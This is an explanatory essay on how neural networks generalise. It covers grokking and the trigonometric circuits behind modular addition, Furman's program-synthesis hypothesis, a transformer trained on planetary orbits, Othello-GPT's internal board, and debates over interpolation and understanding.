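*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to fill in the missing entries of tables, such as the table of all sums modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, like a letter of an unknown alphabet, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. The networks were small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and ordinary layers of neurons.

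In the most striking run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the other half until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get almost all of those entries right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". An engineer who had sensibly stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

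The delay grew quickly as the data shrank. On a table of ways to combine rearrangements of five objects, networks that trained on 25–30% of the entries took 40–50% longer for each percentage point of data removed. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, more than halved the data the networks needed, compared with most other settings. The networks never got beyond memorising some tables, including the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when they had 95% of its entries.

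The delay alone doesn't show that a network has found a method. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui observed the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, the statistical method that Wilson used to reproduce the results with partly random labels. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on tables like those of Power and colleagues. Researchers had to look inside a network that learned to add to find out what had changed.

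### Turning addition into rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover a trained network's algorithms from its parameters and internal activity. Their transformer had one layer of attention and one layer of 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. It had roughly 227,000 parameters, about 59 for each training pair, which was more than enough to memorise them. It soon fitted the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

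By then the network represented each number as a point on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles. The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 is small enough to follow by hand. The numbers 0 to 4 are 72° apart on the circle, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the points: (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

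cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59

The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144°, which is the position of the number 2. Adding the angles directly gives the same result, since 216° + 288° = 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°.

The network turns this point into an answer by giving each candidate c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where a and b are the two numbers, p is the modulus and 2π is a full turn. The frequency k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Modulo 5, they are 72° apart when k = 1 and 144° apart when k = 2. For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, and every other candidate scores less.

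| Candidate c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer here, but modulo 113 it would leave almost no margin, because the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. A second frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so a wrong answer that scores well on one frequency usually scores badly on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

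### Testing the explanation

People can find patterns in any large collection of numbers, including patterns that have no effect on anything. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablations, in which researchers remove or replace part of a network and measure how its performance changes.

Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 433 with values from the formula, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The researchers also kept only the part of the neurons' activity that the algorithm needs, and the loss halved. Removing that part instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that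 gives all 113 answers the same probability.

The original loss was only 0.00000024, so the improvements are tiny in absolute terms. But a wrong explanation could hardly have passed these tests, since replacing most of a network's neurons with the wrong formula should ruin its performance. The explanation isn't quite complete, because the five frequencies account for only 95% of the variation in the scores.

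### How the method replaced memorisation

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to trace how it developed across saved copies of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. A network that relies on memorized answers hardly needs the frequencies, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

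| Phase | Passes through the data | Inside the network | Performance on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The five frequencies play no part | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The algorithm gradually takes over on the training pairs | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear and the weights shrink | Rises suddenly to nearly perfect |

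A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that carries out an identifiable computation. This one formed gradually over 8,000 passes, while the loss on new pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came only when the network dropped its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the correct ones on new pairs.

The cause seems to have been weight decay. After memorisation, the training loss was close to zero but the penalty on large weights was not, and the algorithm could fit the same pairs with smaller weights. Networks without weight decay or some other regularisation never generalised on this task. Power and colleagues' slow run had no weight decay, but it used small random batches of data, and they found that this noise also helps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers have explained grokking as a competition between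 a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this explanation to predict, correctly, that a network can go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples.

The network fitted the same pairs almost perfectly by two different methods, memorisation early in training and trigonometry later. A defender of the explanatory claim can reply that the formula for empirical risk includes a regularisation term as well as the errors, and that the trigonometric algorithm had the lower total. This explains why the algorithm replaced memorisation, but not why the algorithm was trigonometric. People have fitted curves with sums of cosines for two centuries, but a statistician chooses cosines before fitting begins, whereas this network came to use them during training, from data that contained only pairs of symbols and their sums.

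The result is less of a problem for the limit claim. Every number appeared in the training data, so the network filled gaps in a table and didn't have to extrapolate. But interpolation requires some idea of which examples are close together, and these symbols came with no order. The network had to arrange them in a circle before it could interpolate.

Nanda and colleagues are cautious about how widely their approach applies. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and the two measures apply only to small networks on this task. Nobody could have used them to predict when the network would generalise, because defining them required knowing the algorithm the network eventually learned.

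### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks also put the numbers on a circle but add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 pairs. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock. The Clock has to multiply the two inputs' cosines and sines, which attention makes easy. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention to weight every token equally, the network still learned to add perfectly, but with a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

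The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Modulo 5, three pairs add up to 2: 1 and 1, 0 and 2, and 3 and 4. Their midpoints are at different distances from the centre, but all three lie on one straight line through it, at an angle of either 72° or 252°. Doubling either angle gives 144°, the position of 2. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons can compute an absolute value.

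This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but some come close. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is almost zero for such pairs. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. It got 32.8% of the sums right with only one of its circles, 91.4% with three, and 100% with six.

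The extra factor lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart by looking at a network's outputs. If a network uses the Pizza, its confidence in the right answer should depend on the difference between the two inputs. This was true of the network with fixed attention. When Zhong and colleagues left that network with only one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

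Zhong and colleagues could also move networks from one algorithm to the other by adjusting how much attention the networks used, and wider networks needed more attention to become Clocks. Some networks seemed to combine the two. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Many of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the details of those networks' algorithms for future research. So knowing the training data and that a network got every sum right was not enough to tell how it added.

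The Clock and the Pizza can be seen as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an ancient way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In one Pizza network modulo 59, the neurons with frequency 15 respond strongly to numbers about 4 apart, since 59/15 is 3.93. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other spacings, and only the right answer fits them all. The same description applies to a Clock network.

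This discovery means that training may be less arbitrary than Zhong and colleagues' results suggest. The finer description still matters for predicting errors, because only the Pizza is weak on opposite numbers. But it didn't explain how the neurons carry out the doubling step. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had checked this step by listing the neurons' outputs for every possible input, which confirmed what the neurons compute but treated them as a black box. The paper set out to explain how they compute it.

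### Furman's hypothesis

Modular addition shows that training can produce an algorithm. Zach Furman, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, thinks deep learning in general succeeds because training does this. In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), he proposes that training is in effect a search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from small steps, each of which depends on only a few inputs. He doesn't claim to have invented the idea and says many researchers at the leading AI companies already believe something like it.

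The model for such a search is a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It weights every program that could have produced the data by its length, halving the weight for each extra bit. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore counts about a thousandth as much. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and even approximations take exponentially long. Furman suggests that gradient descent finds similar programs with much less computation.

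The hypothesis would explain the experiment with random labels much as Wilson does, because only the true labels allow a short description. Furman also claims that the short description has parts, like a computer program, and that researchers can find them.

### Why universal approximation explains so little

The universal approximation theorem is a more familiar explanation of what neural networks can do. In one common version, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any permitted error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that error everywhere on the range. A hidden layer is a layer of neurons between input and output, and its nonlinear function must be continuous and not a polynomial. People often cite this theorem to explain why deep learning works.

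But the theorem doesn't limit how many neurons the network may need, and it doesn't show that training would find the right weights. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function, yet people don't use them to build chatbots. Furman describes the usual proofs as constructing something like an enormous lookup table.

The size of the table is the problem. In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that any method of a very broad kind, if it has to approximate every function of a given smoothness, needs a number of parameters that grows at least like

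ε^(−d/r)

where ε is the permitted error, d is the number of inputs and r measures how smooth the functions are. For an error of 0.1 and r = 2, the number is 10^(d/2), leaving out constants. This comes to 10 parameters for two inputs and 10 billion for 20. A cropped picture in the random-label experiment consists of 2,352 numbers, for which the formula gives 10^1,176. There are only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians call this explosive growth the curse of dimensionality.

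The Inception network in that experiment classified most new pictures correctly with 1.6 million parameters. It could do so because it only had to approximate the function that connects photographs to labels, not every smooth function, and that function must have some special structure. Furman thinks the structure is that the task breaks down into steps. If a small circuit of simple logic gates can compute something, a neural network of similar size can too, however many inputs there are.

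Depth separation theorems offer some support. They describe functions that a deep network can compute with few neurons but a shallow network can compute only with a huge number. One example uses the function t(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½), which two neurons can compute. Between 0 and 1, its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying t to its own output gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number. After 20 layers, or 40 neurons, the graph has 1,048,576 straight pieces. Each neuron in a single hidden layer can add only one bend, so a shallow network would need 1,048,575 neurons to produce the same graph.

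These theorems show that some functions benefit from step-by-step computation, but not that recognising frogs is one of them. Furman admits that many of the functions are too artificial to reveal much about practical tasks by themselves. He relies on the pattern across many examples, in which the functions that benefit from depth are consistently the ones that can be built up in stages.

### Whether a program is more than a function

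A reader of Furman's essay with a doctorate in program synthesis, the study of how to generate programs automatically, couldn't see what was new in it. A program computes a function, so searching for a program that matches the data is a kind of curve fitting. Another reader made this point more sharply. A network with its weights is already a program, and all networks with the same architecture are equally long programs. Performance on new examples depends on whether the network computes a simple function. A lookup table and a trigonometric method that give the same answers for all 12,769 pairs generalise equally well.

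Furman replies that between the parameters and the function there is what he calls the effective program. He compares a network to a type of chip made of a general-purpose grid of components. An engineer can configure the grid as a simple or complicated circuit, and the configuration file is the same length either way. Similarly, a network can have neurons that never become active or that duplicate one another, so a large network may contain a small program.

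He also argues that the effective program matters during training, because each gradient descent update depends on the parameters as well as the function they compute. For example, the two-neuron model y = v × max(0, ux) gives y = 2x for positive inputs both when u = 1 and v = 2 and when u = 0.01 and v = 200. If training increases u by 0.01, the slope rises from 2 to 2.02 in the first model and from 2 to 4 in the second. The two models would therefore learn very different things from the next example, even though they compute the same function before the update.

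I think this answers the charge that the distinction is empty.

Furman still has to define an effective program, and he admits that nobody has done this precisely. Programs differ in discrete steps, while weights can change by any amount. If someone gradually changed the weights of a Clock into those of a Pizza, there would be no obvious point at which one algorithm became the other. The mixed networks that Zhong and colleagues found seem to lie somewhere between the two.

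### The microprocessor and the missing programs

Modular addition might also be an exception. Furman concedes that such clean and complete results are very rare, and most of them come from small networks. His other main example is a network that recognises images. Researchers have since traced how a large language model adds, but they can usually explain only a small part of what a model of that size does. If training generally produced programs, we might expect researchers to have found more of them.

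Furman answers that researchers may be using the wrong tools, and he cites an experiment on a machine that certainly runs programs. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with components such as adders, and stores the result.

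One method was to disable each transistor in turn and see which games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others, and a few were necessary for only one. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is still not specialized for that game, because transistors perform simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game. Jonas and Kording found plenty of structure in their data, but none of it led them to the description of the processor that engineering students learn.

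The experiment shows that failing to find a program is weak evidence that none exists. It isn't evidence that one does exist either, since we only know the chip runs programs because people designed it to. People could use Furman's reply to defend almost any claim about hidden structure in networks, so the hypothesis needs support from cases where researchers do find such structure.

Nanda and colleagues also removed parts and measured the damage, but unlike in the chip experiment, they started with a proposed algorithm, which predicted which removals would be harmful and which would not. Their network also did only one thing. Jonas and Kording remark that they might have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, which is almost exactly what a network trained on modular addition does. This may be why that network was so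 much easier to understand than a language model, which uses the same neurons for many tasks.

### How gradient descent could find a program

The most serious gap in the hypothesis is that nobody has shown how gradient descent would search for simple programs. The loss does not measure the length of a program. Weight decay favoured the shorter solution in modular addition, but Furman says it is unclear how widely this explanation applies.

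Gradient descent also fails to find some very short programs. One is the rule from the discussion of Davis's post, which checks whether certain positions in a string contain an odd number of ones. In a comment on Furman's essay, a reader pointed to research in which the training time grew roughly as n^k, where n is the length of the string and k the number of positions. For a string of 50 digits, n^k is 125,000 for 3 positions and about 10^17 for 10, though the rule is hardly any longer. Furman agrees that such rules are hard for gradient descent, and gives pseudorandom functions as another example. Short programs can generate these functions, but they look random, and he says gradient descent can't learn them in any reasonable time because that would break cryptography.

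Power and colleagues also report that their networks never found the formula x³ + xy² + y, which is only slightly longer than x + y. So the hypothesis can't be that training finds the shortest program, or even that it reliably finds a short one. At most, training favours programs that are simple in some sense specific to gradient descent. Furman suspects these are programs that gradient descent can assemble piece by piece, with each piece lowering the loss as it is added, though he calls this idea speculative.

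Researchers have begun to explain how networks trained on modular addition settle on particular frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how several frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network. The winner depends on how strong each frequency happens to be at the start and how well its waves are aligned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because a network can use them to represent addition, and it derives the choice of frequencies from the statistics of the training data.

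In both explanations, ordinary gradient descent on an ordinary loss produces the waves, without any search through programs. This fits the view that training is curve fitting, and it also fits Furman's view, because the result is still an algorithm that nobody wrote. But both explanations cover only small networks and a single task, whereas Furman's hypothesis is about deep learning in general. If his hypothesis is right, networks trained on data that follow a simple law should often find that law.

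## Models that predict planets or board games, and whether they learn the rules

Planetary motion is a natural test of Furman's hypothesis because a very short law governs it. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that pulls each planet towards the sun. Unlike Kepler's description, Newton's law of gravity also applies to cannonballs.

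A network that learns to predict orbits could therefore do so as Kepler did or as Newton did. A world model is a network's internal representation of the situation or laws behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits and tested whether its world model was Newton's.

### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded every position at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The transformer had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next token in a dataset of 20 billion tokens.

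On solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Predicting that a planet stays where it was gave an average squared error about 6,000 times as large as the model's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times as large 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

These scores don't show which law the network uses, so Vafa and colleagues examined how it learned new tasks from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when the data allow many, as Wilson's polynomial tends toward smooth curves. If a network has learned a world model, it should tend to learn functions consistent with that model.

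One of their simpler tests shows how this works. A counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and the input is a list of its moves. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on square 2, while "right, right" leaves it on square 3. The square is the state, meaning everything about the past that matters for the future. The probe then has five steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
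2. Make a small set of examples, each a list of moves with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Have the copy label lists of moves that were not among the examples.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all, and compare the answers.

If the network works with squares, each copy should give the same label to "right" and "right, right, left", and about half the copies should give different labels to "right" and "right, right". Both checks are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same label would pass the first. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, since the examples may leave out a square, and then either label for it would be acceptable.

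For the planets, the state was their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels were numbers calculated from the state with a simple random formula. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input. The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

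### Five wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives this force as F = G × m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, but it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

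The researchers then fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't have learned the masses from the orbits. To allow for this, the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the training examples. Within a system, only the distance between the planet and its sun then varied. The researchers took five samples of the network's predictions, which they called galaxies. For each sample, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data.

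| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted forces |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow that law. They are weak evidence that the network calculates the cosine of a cosine, because the search had to return a formula however poor the predictions were, and sines and cosines were among its few building blocks.

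A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training data must have included Newton's law many times. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but didn't tell it that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were also poor.

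### From Kepler to Newton

The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each moved in an exact ellipse. A network that could fit an ellipse to a planet's earlier positions could predict the later ones without computing forces, and learning Newton's law would not have improved its predictions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and found another problem with the bins. The network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly. The direction in its lists that best matched the true coordinate accounted for 86% of the variation. Measured this way, the points of a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of positions can't work out distances reliably, let alone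 a force that depends on them. More bins make the problem worse. The formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to small experiments on simple waves implies that twice as many bins require about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. Small errors now built up as a network made new predictions from its old ones, but adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. What the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. Given many, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve. Given only the most recent ones, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Recent positions reveal a planet's velocity, and the force determines how that velocity changes, so the recent positions and the force are enough to calculate the next position.

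Liu and colleagues say the short history makes the network "abandon curve-fitting", referring to what the trained network does with an orbit. Gradient descent fitted the parameters of both networks in the same way, so the descriptive claim is as true of the network that learned forces as of the one that learned ellipses. A defender of the explanatory claim can fairly add that the length of the history is part of the arithmetic, which anyone can read in the code, but it took an experiment to discover what difference the length would make.

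The researchers also knew which law they hoped the model would learn. They assumed that the near future depends only on the recent past, which is a very general assumption, but a scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know in advance that it was the right one to impose.

### A board that the network never saw

A shortcut like the ellipse is harder to find in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on discs all over the board, many of which have changed colour several times.

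In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. Its input was only the list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. Nothing in the input showed that there was a board, or that square C4 is next to B4. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

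They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. (These are unrelated to the inductive bias probe, which uses only outputs.) Each probe classified a square as black, white or empty. The best one misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when its input came from an untrained network.

Only probes with a nonlinear step could do this. Linear probes, which just compute weighted sums, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's, so finding its colour is the exclusive-or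 problem again, which no single weighted sum can solve. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, yours or empty, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours would also score about 75%.

### Why editing is stronger evidence than reading

A probe can find information that the network never uses. A better test of whether the network uses the information would be to alter it inside the network and see whether the output changes.

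Another risk is that the probe, not the network, works out the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe might reconstruct it from any network that keeps a record of the moves. The probe's poor results on an untrained network make this less likely. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with how well simple facts about the input predict the same thing. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies, including the work on Othello. Some of their claims held up, but the input alone largely explained others, so a high score by itself doesn't show that a network has learned what the probe finds.

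Li and colleagues paused Othello-GPT partway through its calculation and altered its activity until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They then let the network finish, without changing the list of moves. If the network uses its internal board, it should now predict the legal moves for the edited board. If it doesn't, the edit should have no effect or simply disrupt its predictions. This edit counts as an intervention on Pearl's ladder, whereas reading the board is observation.

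The researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler edit, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity at each layer.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| One disc changes colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
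| The same, on boards that no legal game can produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes colour, by simple addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc disappears, by simple addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

A clumsy change to hundreds of numbers could disrupt a network in many ways, but it would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular other board. The impossible boards are especially convincing because no game in the training data could have led to them, so the network could not have memorized which moves came next.

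Li and colleagues got the best results by editing five consecutive layers, because later layers partly corrected a change made to only one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing a single layer still had some effect. It suggests that reading one layer may be enough to find a world model, but controlling that model can require editing several, because the network is still building its representation of the board while using it.

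### Later tests of Othello-GPT

Later work has mostly supported the original finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that all seven language models trained on Othello learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sums up several studies as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict moves.

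Othello-GPT seems to use a simpler method alongside this procedure. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the board and the legal moves first became correct. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right moves before it had the right board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods. Other researchers, whom Vafa and colleagues cite, have described an Othello network's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb.

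Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello, with less favorable results. They trained a new transformer whose top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, no better than an untrained network's 0.71. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained network's 0.84.

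This seems to have happened because training encouraged the network to treat boards with the same legal moves as if they were identical. It scored 0.46 for telling such boards apart and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal moves as the real one.

This test was rather narrow, because its inputs were openings of at most ten moves, all made from the same moves in different orders. Training on games also helped a great deal with some new tasks. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The network had evidently learned something reusable about the board, even if it didn't rely on the exact board when the labels were random.

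The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues asked whether a network represents and uses the board for the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network uses the true state when it learns a different task. In both cases, the networks learned roughly as much about the world as their predictions required. Predicting legal moves requires knowing most of the board, but not quite all of it. Ellipses are enough to predict orbits, and a network learned forces when Liu and colleagues gave it only a short history of the orbit.

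This gives the explanatory claim some support, because someone who thought hard about the two tasks might have predicted the outcome. But they probably would not have guessed that the network would divide the discs into "mine" and "yours", or that it would use a second method late in the game.

### Whether fitted models only interpolate

People who make the limit claim often say that fitted models can interpolate but not extrapolate. With one input, it is obvious which points lie between the examples. With more inputs, "between" needs a definition, and a point usually counts as between the examples if it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For points on a flat sheet, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

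Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this definition to dispute the saying in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They argue that when the data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training examples. Pictures have thousands of dimensions, so a network that classifies new pictures correctly is nearly always extrapolating.

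A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each example consists of independent random numbers and there are 99 training examples. The chance that the first number of a new example lies between the smallest and largest seen in training is 98%. The chance that this holds for all of its numbers is 13% if there are 100 of them, and about two in a billion if there are 1,000. Every point inside the hull meets this condition, but most points that meet it are still outside, because the hull fills only part of the box that these ranges define. The number of examples needed to make a new point likely to fall inside the hull grows extremely fast with the dimension. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that when there are more dimensions than examples, the hull is flat, like a triangle drawn between three points in a room. A new point has practically no chance of landing exactly on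 it.

The numbers that make up a real picture, however, depend on one another. Freeborn describes a reply by the AI researcher François Chollet, based on the idea that natural data lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. If a camera circles a statue, each photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but only the camera's angle changes from one photograph to the next. On this view, interpolation should mean moving between examples along the surface.

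The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle around the origin, at angles of 0° and 90°. Their convex hull is the straight line between them, where the two coordinates always add up to 1. The point halfway along the arc, at 45°, is about (0.71, 0.71). Its coordinates add up to about 1.41, so it is outside the hull and counts as extrapolation when the points are described by their coordinates. When they are described by their angles, it counts as interpolation, because 45° is between 0° and 90°.

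*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tested this reply on networks that classified handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 pictures. The last layer before the output had 128 neurons. Bonnasse-Gahot trained another network to compress their activity into a few numbers and then rebuild it. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in this smaller space most of the new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers. But being inside the hull was not a good guide to whether the network would classify a picture correctly. Closeness to the training examples was a better guide, as one would expect of a system that interpolates.

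Freeborn thinks that both sides are probably right, each by its own definition. If so, the saying that networks only interpolate is unclear until people specify the space in which they measure "between". Training produced the small space in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment, just as the network that learned modular addition first had to arrange the numbers in a circle. Anyone who chooses the space after seeing the result can describe almost any success as interpolation.

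The saying also fits the planet and board game results badly. Vafa and colleagues found that the network's force predictions failed even on the states most similar to those in its training examples. Othello-GPT gave the right moves for boards that could never occur in a game. Each square of those boards was in a familiar condition and only the combination was new, but handling new combinations of familiar parts is much of what people mean by going beyond the data.

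### Fractured understanding

Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University London, wants to replace such disputes with a definition of understanding that doesn't require a human mind. Under this definition, a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four criteria. It must contain an adequate model of some aspect of the target. The model must track the property without memorising it. The parts of the model must have stable links to the parts of the target, such as the rule that each token stands for one square. Finally, the system must be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

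Freeborn concludes that Othello-GPT meets all four criteria for the state of the board, and that the network Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits meets them for one property but fails for another.

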